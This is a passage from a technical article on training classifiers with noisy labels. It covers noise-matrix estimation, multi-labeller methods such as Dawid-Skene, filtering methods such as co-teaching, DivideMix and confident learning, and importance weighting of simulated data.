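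Forward correction has a weaker guarantee, since it assumes a network flexible enough to reproduce the posterior, but it tends to work better. Patrini and colleagues suggest numerical problems with inverting the matrix as one possible cause. The shape of the loss may also matter. Under backward correction with cross-entropy, the loss on a positive label is $-1.5\ln p+0.5\ln(1-p)$, which falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches 1, so a network that can memorise its labels can reduce its loss without limit. Under forward correction, the predicted probability of observing a positive label never drops below 0.1, and no single label can contribute a loss above 2.3.

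A third option is to weight the examples. In *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, Liu and Tao (2014) multiply each example's loss by the true probability of its label divided by the recorded probability. If the positive class has a recorded posterior of 0.45 and a true posterior of 0.58, positive labels get a weight of 1.30 and negative labels 0.76. The positive labels then make up 58% of the total weight instead of 45%.

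### Two readings of the same labels

All these corrections need the noise rates. Suppose we have unlimited noisy data and the recorded posterior ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. The noise in our example would produce this range if some examples were certainly positive and others certainly negative. But the labels could also be perfect, with classes that overlap so much that every example has between a 10% and a 70% chance of being positive. Any $p_+$ up to 0.3 combined with any $p_-$ up to 0.1 fits equally well. The table shows what the extreme combinations imply for an example with a recorded posterior of 0.45.

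| Positives mislabelled | Negatives mislabelled | Right threshold | True posterior at 0.45 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.58 | positive |
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | negative |
| 30% | 0% | 0.35 | 0.64 | positive |
| 0% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.39 | negative |

So the noise rates are not identifiable, and neither is the best decision for any example between 0.35 and 0.55.

Ranking the examples doesn't require the noise rates, as the On/Off labels showed. Neither does minimising the balanced error, which is one minus the balanced accuracy. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that the same classifier minimises it on noisy and on true labels. This classifier thresholds the recorded posterior at the share of examples labelled positive, which can be counted from the data. Physicists use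 the same result to train on two mixed samples of unknown purity. However, Menon and colleagues prove that balanced error is essentially the only error measure with this property. Minimising the ordinary error rate requires an assumption that rules out all but one row of the table.

### Anchor points and irreducibility

An anchor point is an example whose features make its true class certain. At an anchor point for class $i$, the recorded posterior is row $i$ of the noise matrix. With two classes, if both have anchor points, the lowest recorded posterior is $p_-$ and the highest is $1-p_+$. Liu and Tao estimate the noise rates from these extremes. Assuming anchor points for both classes therefore selects the first row of the table.

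For more than two classes, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels with an ordinary loss. For each class, they find the example with the highest predicted probability of that label and use the network's probabilities for that example as the class's row in the matrix. The highest prediction is often an outlier, so they usually take the 97th percentile instead. They then retrain with the corrected loss.

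In 2013, Scott and others proposed a slightly weaker condition called mutual irreducibility, which requires that neither class's feature distribution be a mixture containing a share of the other's. The true posterior then gets arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, though it may do so only for very rare examples and may never reach either value. The estimates of the noise rates again come from the extremes of the recorded posterior.

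This can fail in gamma-ray astronomy, where the background includes gamma-like cosmic-ray electrons, so the background distribution contains a share of the gamma-ray distribution. Suppose even the most gamma-like images have only an 80% chance of being gamma rays. With the noise rates of our example, the highest recorded posterior is $0.1+0.6\times0.8=0.58$. The estimator then puts the mislabelling rate for gamma rays at 42%, when the true rate is 30%. More data would not reveal this error, which moves the threshold from 0.40 to 0.34.

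### How much is lost by estimating the matrix

Patrini and colleagues compared known and estimated matrices by adding noise to clean datasets. In MNIST's digits, for example, they relabelled 60% of the 2s as 7s and 60% of the 7s as 1s. In CIFAR-100, whose classes are arranged in groups of five, they gave 60% of each class the label of the next class in its group. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, they flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other.

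| Training loss | IMDB | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, uncorrected | 71.4% | 53.0% | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Backward, known matrix | 83.6% | 93.0% | 74.3% | 36.8% |
| Forward, known matrix | 84.7% | 97.3% | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Backward, estimated matrix | 82.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 84.2% | 64.9% | 77.6% | 15.9% |

Forward correction with the known matrix comes within 4 points of training on the original labels in every column. This holds even on the image datasets, where the most common label of a noisy class is wrong, so a classifier that ignores the noise must fail.

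With an estimated matrix, the correction keeps nearly all of its benefit on IMDB and none of it on CIFAR-100. The estimator's search for anchor points can explain much of this difference. To fill in the row for 7s, for example, it picks the image most likely to be labeled "7". But 60% of the 2s and only 40% of the 7s have that label, so it picks a 2 and copies the wrong row. The search works only if each label is more common in its own class than in any other, which means each diagonal entry of $T$ must be the largest in its column. IMDB meets this condition, but every class in CIFAR-100 violates it, so the estimator takes every row from the wrong class.

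When Patrini and colleagues flipped only 20% of the labels in each affected class, correcting with the estimated noise matrix worked as well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as correcting with the known one. But the correction improved on plain cross-entropy by only 0.2 points on MNIST and 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, because the noise had done little damage.

They also tried a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, computing the matrix from 50,000 photographs that also had true labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.94% to 69.84%. Training on only the 50,000 true labels gave 75.19%, so the true labels were far more useful for training than for estimating a matrix. The best result, 80.38%, came from training on the million noisy labels with forward correction and then on the true labels.

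### Minimum volume

With three or more classes, one can estimate the matrix $T$ without anchor points. Because $\tilde\eta=T^{\top}\eta$, every recorded posterior is a weighted average of the rows of $T$. For three classes, the rows are the corners of a triangle that contains all the recorded posteriors. Many larger triangles also contain them, so VolMinNet chooses the smallest by training a network with forward correction and a penalty on the volume spanned by $T$.

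The smallest triangle is correct if the true posteriors are spread widely enough. Roughly, they must surround the circle inscribed in the triangle of all possible probabilities. Photographs that are certainly not dogs but could be cats or wolves help fix one edge, even if no photograph is certainly a cat. With two classes, the triangle becomes a line segment, and the shortest segment containing the recorded posteriors runs from 0.1 to 0.7 in our example. Anchor points give the same answer, so minimizing volume adds nothing in the two-class case.

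Another approach assumes that a trained model's predictions can be used to identify correct labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on examples whose labels agree with earlier predictions. It then uses the network's predicted probabilities in place of the true classes to estimate how often each class receives each label. If the network has learned a common labelling error, the estimated noise rates will not include that error.

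### An estimate with an error bound

The anchor-point method depends on the predicted probabilities at a few extreme examples, and networks often get these wrong. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single anchor point with a group of examples:

1. Split the noisy data in half. On the first half, train a score that separates examples labelled $i$ from all others.
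2. On the second half, accept the examples with the highest scores. Choose the cutoff that gives the accepted group the largest share of label $i$, subject to a minimum group size.
3. Use the shares of the labels in the accepted group as row $i$ of the matrix.

The score only has to rank examples well, which is easier than predicting probabilities. If the selection is fixed before the labels are counted, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in every entry of row $i$ is at most

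$$\frac{2}{T_{ii}-\max_{l\neq i}T_{li}}\,(R_i+\varepsilon_i)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{m_i}}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of accepted examples, $K$ is the number of classes, and $R_i$ is the smallest share of examples from other true classes that any group of the required size could contain. $\varepsilon_i$ measures how far the learned selection falls short of the best one, judged by the noisy labels. The denominator is the margin by which label $i$ is more common in its own class than in any other. The anchor search also depends on this margin being positive. In our binary example, where the margin is 0.6, 20,000 accepted examples with $R_i=1\%$ and $\varepsilon_i=0$ give a bound of $0.033+0.019$, or about 0.05, at 95% confidence.

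Like an anchor point, $R_i$ depends on the true classes, so we cannot determine its size from noisy data. If the labels in our example were perfect and the classes overlapped, $R_i$ for the positives would be at least 0.3, and the method would wrongly estimate that at least 30% of them are mislabelled.

The practical algorithms also have looser bounds, because they choose the cutoff on the same examples they count. For the steps above, the last term becomes $\sqrt{1000\,(\ln 8m+\ln(4K/\delta))/m_i}$, where $m$ is the size of the second half. If the second half has a million examples and 20,000 are accepted, this term exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A second algorithm trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for rejecting an example. With a hundred penalties, the last term of its bound is only about 0.03, but the first term divides any shortfall of the classifier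 by the share of examples accepted. At 1% acceptance, a shortfall of 0.001 adds 0.33 to the bound in our example.

The result is more informative about how fast the error shrinks. For a fixed accepted share, the sampling term falls with the square root of the sample size, regardless of the number of features. The anchor-point term can fall as slowly as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $s$ is the smoothness of the posterior. At that rate, with $s=1$ and 100 features, a thousand times more data would reduce the term by about 7%. In experiments on images of letters and digits, the errors of both new algorithms kept falling as the sample grew, while that of the anchor-point method levelled off. De Juan and colleagues warn that the method needs separate training for every class and may do poorly on rare ones.

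### Matrix estimation on medical images

Most of these guarantees assume class-conditional noise. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested cases where that assumption fails. They compared ten methods, including VolMinNet and T-Revision, which starts from approximate anchor points and adjusts the matrix during training. One dataset was PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue images. For instance-dependent noise, they drew each image's wrong label from the classes that were plausible according to a trained network. The table gives accuracy on true labels at the point in training when accuracy on a noisy validation set was highest.

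| Method | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Instance-dependent, 20% | Instance-dependent, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% | 76.3% |
| T-Revision | 94.9% | 87.2% | 91.5% | 63.4% |
| VolMinNet | 96.0% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 72.2% |

Both methods beat plain cross-entropy only under light symmetric noise. When symmetric noise exceeded 50%, the error in VolMinNet's estimated matrix grew sharply and its accuracy fell. Instance-dependent noise has no single matrix to estimate, and both methods did worse than plain cross-entropy under it. The gap was much larger on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with very uneven class sizes, where cross-entropy reached 66.5% at 50% instance-dependent noise and the two matrix methods reached about 35%.

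Even a perfect matrix could not have helped much with symmetric noise, since nine-class problems are immune to it at rates of up to 89%. Memorisation was what lowered accuracy. By the last epochs at 50% symmetric noise, accuracy had dropped to 52% for both cross-entropy and T-Revision, and to 57% for VolMinNet. Loss correction puts the minimum of the loss in the right place for unlimited data, but it doesn't stop a network from memorising a finite sample.

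### Several labels for each example

Repeated labels provide information that single labels can't. If several people label the same example and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, which already rules out the reading with no noise. Two labels per example are still not enough to determine the rates. Suppose that two labellers have the same error rates and err independently, that 40% of all labels are positive, and that both labels are positive for 25% of examples. Two explanations fit:

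| | Half the examples are positive | A fifth are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives labelled positive | 70% | 100% |
| Negatives labelled positive | 10% | 25% |
| One given label positive | 40% | 40% |
| Two labels both positive | 25% | 25% |
| Three labels all positive | 17.2% | 21.3% |

A third label for each example distinguishes between noise rates that two labels cannot. Three labels are also needed when the labellers have different error rates, as counting the unknowns shows. With two classes, each of the three labellers has two error rates, and the class proportions add a seventh unknown. The labellers' answers can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies because the eight must sum to one. With two labellers, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies.

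The general result, which rests on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, is that if three labels are independent given the true class and each labeller's noise matrix has an inverse, the frequencies of their combined answers determine all three matrices and the class proportions. The frequencies don't determine which class is which, but assuming that labellers are mostly right usually resolves this. *InstanT* (2023) gives a proof that three labels are enough and two are not, even when the noise matrix varies with the features.

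The three labels need not come from three people. For photographs with several tags, *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that the noisy tags for two other classes can serve as the second and third labels if they are independent given the true label of the first class. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) handles labellers who can only narrow down the possible classes. It sorts them into three groups and treats each group's combined answers as one label.

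### The Dawid-Skene estimator

The standard way to compute the matrices dates from 1979 and bears the names of the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It gives each labeller $r$ a separate noise matrix $T^{(r)}$ and finds the matrices and class proportions under which the observed labels are most probable. It does this by alternating between estimating the true labels and estimating the matrices:

1. For each example $n$, set the initial probability $q_n(k)$ of each class $k$ to the share of labellers who chose it.
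2. Treat these probabilities as fractional true labels. The class proportion $\pi_k$ is the average of $q_n(k)$ over all examples. The entry $T^{(r)}_{kj}$ is the share of class $k$ that labeller $r$ called $j$, with each example counted in proportion to $q_n(k)$.
3. Recompute each example's probabilities from the matrices. If labeller $r$ gave it the label $j_r$, then $q_n(k)$ is proportional to $\pi_k\prod_r T^{(r)}_{k j_r}$.
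4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum.

Unlike a majority vote, this method gives more weight to good labellers. Suppose that the classes are equally common, labeller A is right 95% of the time and labellers B and C are each right 60% of the time. If A says "positive" and the other two say "negative", step 3 compares $0.95\times0.4\times0.4=0.152$ for the positive class with $0.05\times0.6\times0.6=0.018$ for the negative. The example therefore has an 89% probability of being positive, whereas a majority vote would label it negative.

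### When labellers share their errors

The product in step 3 is valid only if the labellers err independently. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, B is right 70% of the time and C copies B. A agrees with B on $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=62\%$ of the examples. Dawid-Skene cannot represent copying, so it fits the perfect agreement between B and C by estimating that both are always right. It therefore estimates that A, which agrees with B on 62% of the examples, is right 62% of the time. This solution reproduces all the observed frequencies exactly, so more data will not correct it. The final labels are B's and are 70% accurate, while A's labels alone would have been 80% accurate.

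With three labellers, the model has as many unknowns as the data have frequencies, so independence cannot be tested. A fourth labeller raises the frequencies to 15 and the unknowns to only 9, which makes some kinds of dependence detectable. An error that all four share remains undetectable because they agree on the wrong answer.

Language models are now often used as cheap labellers, and their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed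 more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are tempting enough to mislead even unrelated labellers, which still violates the independence assumption. Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys could also contribute, because two good models would then agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

A majority vote among such models can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The weaker models in the vote may explain some of the gap, but if most of the models were right well over half the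 time and made errors independently, the vote would almost always be right.

Shared errors also distort accuracy estimates when one model's answers stand in for the true labels. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their right answers as wrong on questions it answered incorrectly. They recommend calibrating the error estimates for each pair of judge and model against true labels.

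## Filtering and relabelling suspect examples

Correcting the loss does not stop a network from memorising wrong labels. Other methods try to identify individual labels that are probably wrong, then drop them, replace them or give them less weight. Most of these methods rely on the fact that a network usually fits correct labels before wrong ones.

### Why correct labels come first

A large network can fit meaningless labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. With unchanged training settings, their networks fitted the training labels perfectly, but their error rate on new images was 90%, the same as guessing.

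Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from 100 random starting points. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. With random labels, examples differed much less in how often the network classified them correctly. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise the exceptions later.

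The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this order by how gradients add up. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, with the errors spread evenly. Then 60% of the cat photographs are labelled "cat", and about 4% carry each of the other labels. An untrained network gives every class a probability of 10%. Under cross-entropy, the average push on a class's logit is its share of the labels minus its predicted probability. That is +0.5 for "cat" and about −0.06 for every other class, so the wrong labels have little effect at first. Once the network has learned the shared pattern, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels, and the network can reduce that loss only by memorising them.

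### The loss as a noise detector

Before it memorises the labels, a flexible network roughly reproduces the recorded posterior, so an example labelled $j$ has a loss of about $-\ln\tilde\eta_j(x)$. For the cats, this is $-\ln 0.6\approx 0.5$ for a correct label and $-\ln 0.044\approx 3.1$ for a wrong one. Small-loss selection trains only on low-loss examples.

A high loss means that a label is unusual among similar examples, but the label may still be correct. Filtering therefore works best where the most common label is the correct one. Given unlimited data, a classifier trained on the noisy labels without filtering would also get those cases right, so the main benefit of filtering is to stop the classifier from memorising wrong labels.

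### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each batch of 128 examples:

1. Each network computes the loss of every example.
2. Each network selects a share $R$ of the batch, taking the smallest losses.
3. Each network updates its weights using the examples that the other one selected.

In epoch $T$ the share of examples kept is $R=1-\tau\min(T/10,\,1)$, so the networks use nearly all the data at first and drop a fraction $\tau$ from the tenth epoch on. Han and colleagues set $\tau$ to the true noise rate, which they assume is known. The networks swap selections because a network that chooses its own examples can reinforce its mistakes. Training on a mislabelled example lowers its loss, so the network is more likely to select it again.

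Co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other, reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when half the labels were wrong at random. Plain training reached 48.9%, and MentorNet, in which a single network selects its own examples, reached 71.1%. When 45% of each class carried the label of one particular other class, co-teaching reached 72.6%, plain training 49.5% and MentorNet 58.1%. Exchanging examples therefore helped far more against structured noise, with a lead over MentorNet of 14.5 points compared with 2.9 for random noise.

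Accuracy depends heavily on the share of examples the networks drop. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, dropping 25% of the examples gave 75.9% accuracy, dropping 50% gave 91.3%, dropping 62.5% gave 98.6% and dropping 75% gave 79.4%. Matching the drop rate to the true noise rate was therefore not the best setting, and finding a better one required test accuracy on true labels. Han and colleagues suggest estimating an unknown noise rate from validation data, but it can be identified from noisy labels alone only under assumptions such as the existence of anchor points.

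### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, replace the fixed drop rate with a statistical fit, and they discard only the suspect labels, not the images. Two networks first train normally for a warm-up period, which lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. In each later epoch:

1. Each network computes the loss $\ell_i$ of every example and fits a mixture of two Gaussian curves to the losses. The curve with the lower mean represents correct labels.
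2. Each example gets a clean probability $w_i$, the probability that its loss came from the lower curve.
3. The other network uses these probabilities to split its training data. It keeps the labels of examples with $w_i\ge 0.5$ and treats the rest as unlabelled.
4. For each kept label $y_i$, it trains on the compromise $w_iy_i+(1-w_i)p_i$, where $p_i$ is its own prediction.
5. Each unlabelled image gets a pseudo-label, meaning a model's own prediction used as a training label. Here it is the average prediction of both networks.
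6. The network sharpens all these labels towards their most probable class and trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

If the weights and means of the two curves are $\pi_1,\mu_1$ and $\pi_2,\mu_2$ and their variances are $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the clean probability is

$$w_i=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal N(\ell_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}.$$

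Suppose an image labelled "cat" has $w=0.8$, and the network gives it a 30% probability of being a cat and 70% of being a dog. Weighting the label by 0.8 and the network's prediction by 0.2 gives a compromise of 86% cat. Sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the cat probability to 97%.

Li and colleagues replaced 80% of CIFAR-10's labels with random ones, which left about 72% wrong because some random labels were right by chance. Plain training peaked at 62.9% test accuracy and ended at 26.1%, while DivideMix ended at 92.9%. With 40% of labels moved to similar classes, final accuracy was 92.1% for DivideMix and 72.3% for plain training. On the million clothing photographs with natural noise, DivideMix reached 74.76%, slightly less than the 75.19% that Patrini and colleagues got from just 50,000 true labels.

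With similar-class noise, replacing the two networks with a single network that splits its own data lowered performance by only 1.5 points, whereas leaving out the compromise labels in step 4 lowered it by 5.8. Some self-confirmation remains, and the survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) describes a later method, Robust LR, meant to reduce it.

Similar-class noise also disrupts the warm-up, because the network soon fits the wrong labels too. Most losses then approach zero, and the two curves become hard to separate. DivideMix therefore penalises confident predictions during warm-up. It does not need the noise rate as an input, but Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight of the unlabelled images in the loss. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, this weight ranged from 0 at 20% noise to 50 at 90%.

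### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) search for label errors before training the final classifier. They use four-fold cross-validation, so that each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that example. The threshold $t_j$ for class $j$ is the average predicted probability of $j$ among the examples labelled $j$. An example counts as class $j$ if its predicted probability of $j$ is at least $t_j$. If several classes meet their thresholds, the example counts as the most probable of them. A label is suspect if the example counts as a different class. The user removes the examples with suspect labels and trains on the rest, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples.

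Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. If the thresholds are 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes, an image labelled "dog" with a 62% probability of being a fox is suspect, but an image labelled "fox" with a 70% probability of being a dog is not, because the model is usually more confident than that about dogs.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning can find every label error exactly if the noise is class-conditional, each label is most common in its own class, and each example's predicted probabilities equal the row of the noise matrix for its true class. They also prove versions that allow errors in the predictions, as long as no error moves a probability across its threshold. But the ideal predictions require features that reveal every example's true class, which would make every example an anchor point. When classes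 overlap, a suspect label may just belong to an ambiguous image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

### Early-learning regularisation

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) keeps every example and every label, but adds a term to the loss that holds the network to its earlier predictions:

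$$-\ln p_i(\tilde y_i)+\lambda\ln\Big(1-\sum_k p_i(k)\,t_i(k)\Big).$$

Here $p_i(k)$ is the current predicted probability of class $k$ for example $i$, and $t_i(k)$ is a running average of earlier predictions. The second term decreases as the two agree more closely.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has the label "cat", but the running average is 95% dog and 5% cat. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the network is certain of "cat". With $\lambda=3$, the full loss is lowest when "cat" has a probability of about 3%. The extra term is needed because when the same researchers instead used the running averages as training targets with ordinary cross-entropy, the targets eventually fitted the noise too.

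### A systematic error that passes every filter

All four methods rely on what a network learns early, which includes any consistent mistake in the labels. Such a mistake creates a strong correlation between inputs and labels, and *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts that deep linear networks, a simplified model of deep learning, learn the strongest correlations first.

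In a hypothetical set of 10,000 X-rays, 5,000 show a disease. Of these, 500 show it at an early stage, with a recognisable appearance that annotators label "healthy" 90% of the time. Of the other 9,500 labels, 10% are wrong at random. Suppose a network trained on this set has learned the proportion of each label in each group but has not memorised any examples.

| X-ray shows | Recorded label | Number | Label is | Loss | Filter |
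|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | diseased | 4,050 | right | 0.1 | keeps |
| Advanced disease | healthy | 450 | wrong | 2.3 | drops |
| No disease | healthy | 4,500 | right | 0.1 | keeps |
| No disease | diseased | 500 | wrong | 2.3 | drops |
| Early disease | healthy | 450 | wrong | 0.1 | keeps |
| Early disease | diseased | 50 | right | 2.3 | drops |

Dropping the 1,000 high-loss examples reduces the share of wrong labels from 14% to 5%. But it also removes every correctly labelled case of early disease, so the share of wrong labels among early cases rises from 90% to 100%. A classifier trained on the remaining data classifies every early case as healthy. Its predictions also match every label in a test set cleaned by the same filter, so the test doesn't reveal the error.

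Co-teaching doesn't help, because both networks learn from the same labels. Raising its drop rate to the true 14% removes another 400 examples, of which only about 20 would be mislabelled. DivideMix replaces the 50 correct labels with the pseudo-label "healthy". Confident learning flags the same 1,000 examples, because early cases have a 90% predicted probability of being healthy, which is above the method's 0.83 threshold for "healthy" (the threshold for "diseased" is 0.80). Early-learning regularisation holds the network to the "healthy" prediction it made early in training.

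### Rare and difficult examples

Filters also discard correctly labelled examples. Some of the examples Arpit and colleagues studied were hard to classify after one epoch even without added noise, and a loss-based filter would treat them as mislabelled. Images from an unfamiliar instrument can also look suspect because they are hard to classify.

Filtering by loss is especially likely to discard correctly labelled examples of rare classes. Ma and colleagues tested co-teaching on DermaMNIST, a skin-image dataset with very uneven class sizes, at 20% instance-dependent noise, and gave it the true noise rate. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes because their losses were higher than those of most mislabelled images, and its accuracy on both classes was zero.

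### Filtering on medical images

The table shows more results from their benchmark. As before, accuracy is measured on true labels, at the point in training when accuracy on noisy validation labels was highest. DISC, a 2023 method, selects labels by the network's confidence in two views of each image and relabels some of the rest. The last three datasets have natural label errors. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain photographs of the retina, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

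| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Co-teaching | DivideMix | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, symmetric 20% | 91.3% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 88.7% |
| PathMNIST, symmetric 50% | 93.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| PathMNIST, symmetric 90% | 9.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| PathMNIST, instance-dependent 20% | 93.4% | 90.3% | 92.9% | 88.2% |
| PathMNIST, instance-dependent 50% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 84.1% |
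| PathMNIST, instance-dependent 90% | 11.1% | 17.3% | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| DermaMNIST, instance-dependent 20% | 80.6% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| DermaMNIST, instance-dependent 50% | 66.5% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| DRTiD, natural | 59.4% | 36.9% | 52.7% | 44.3% |
| Kaggle DR+, natural | 67.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| CheXpert, natural | 34.3% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 33.6% |

Filtering improved results on PathMNIST by 8 to 13 points at 50% instance-dependent noise. At 50% symmetric noise, cross-entropy did better than all three filters if training stopped at the right time. If training continued, cross-entropy fell to 52% by the last epochs, while co-teaching was still at 83%. This would be expected if filtering mainly prevents memorisation. At 90% noise, every method was close to guessing.

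The filters did worst on DRTiD, where community health workers labelled the training data and experts labelled the test data. Co-teaching failed completely on two of the five severity grades. Uneven class sizes probably explain part of this. When Ma and colleagues made PathMNIST's largest class 100 times the size of its smallest, co-teaching and DISC still beat cross-entropy on overall accuracy at 20% noise but did worse on the rare classes.

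Ma and colleagues then modified DISC by giving each class its own confidence threshold, softening the labels during warm-up and adding a robust loss. These changes raised its accuracy on DRTiD from 44.3% to 58.2%, slightly below that of training with cross-entropy. On CheXpert, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 41.2%, well above the cross-entropy result.

### Methods that claim to need no noise rate

Some recent methods are designed to work when the share of wrong labels is unknown. *Detect and Correct* (Grinberg, Harel and colleagues, 2025) fits two Gaussian curves to the losses, sets the cutoff automatically and applies forward correction only to the suspect examples. The method was significantly better than VolMinNet in three of six comparisons and significantly worse in one. It relies on an assumption about how the losses are distributed instead of a known noise rate. On the invented X-rays,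 the upper curve would contain 10% of the examples, although 14% of the labels are wrong. Grinberg and colleagues warn that detection errors could spoil the correction when the noise is highly structured.

Sheng, Sun and colleagues went further in *CA2C* (2025) and described their method as free of prior knowledge. Two networks train briefly on the recorded labels, then supply each other's training labels. The first lists the two most probable classes for each image, and the second trains mainly on the class that has appeared most often in that image's lists. The second marks all but its own two most probable classes as wrong, and the first learns to give the classes marked wrong low probabilities.

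On CIFAR-100 with 40% similar-class noise, CA2C reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for DivideMix and 27.3% for plain training. The gain over plain training was smaller on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with about 20% natural noise, where CA2C reached 86.8%, plain training 84.5% and Co-teaching 61.9%.

CA2C doesn't take a noise rate as an input, but Sheng and colleagues use accuracy on true test labels to justify two of its settings, the number of classes in each list and the weight on the most frequent class. They varied both on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise. The user must also choose the length of the warm-up, which matters because the algorithm doesn't use the recorded labels afterwards. If both networks learn a systematic error during warm-up, the few correct labels that contradict it have no further influence.

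## Reweighting simulated data to match real data

Simulated events have correct labels, but some kinds of event are often more or less common than in real data. Importance weighting leaves the events unchanged but makes some count more than others in training, so that the weighted sample resembles the real one.

### Deriving the weights

Let $p_s$ be the density of the source (the simulator) and $p_t$ that of the target (the real data). Multiplying and dividing by $p_s$ turns the risk on real data into an average over simulated events:

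$$R_t(f)=\mathbb E_t\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb E_s\left[\frac{p_t(x,y)}{p_s(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

The fraction is the weight of an event. As it stands, it depends on the real labels, which nobody has. Under covariate shift, however, $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both distributions and cancels. This leaves the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)},$$

which depends only on the features.

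Suppose telescope images are either faint or bright, and 90% of the simulated images but only 10% of the real ones are faint. Faint images get a weight of $0.1/0.9=1/9$ and bright ones a weight of $0.9/0.1=9$. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of faint images and 20% of bright ones, its error rate is 6.5% in the simulation and 18.5% on real data. Among 1,000 simulated events, the 900 faint ones have a total weight of 100 and the 100 bright ones a total weight of 900. The weighted error rate is therefore $0.1\times5\%+0.9\times20\%=18.5\%$, which matches the error rate on real data.

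The correction makes the sample less informative, because 100 events now carry 90% of the weight. If the loss has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every event, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ events has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Equating the two gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times(1/9)^2+100\times 9^2}\approx 123.$$

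So the 1,000 simulated events are worth about 123 real ones.

### A classifier that supplies the density ratio

Counting works for two bins but not for images with thousands of pixels. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell real events from simulated ones. It needs no true labels, since everyone knows which events came from the simulator. With $n_s$ simulated and $n_t$ real events, the ideal classifier gives an event with features $x$ the following probability of being real:

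$$d(x)=\frac{n_t\,p_t(x)}{n_t\,p_t(x)+n_s\,p_s(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}.$$

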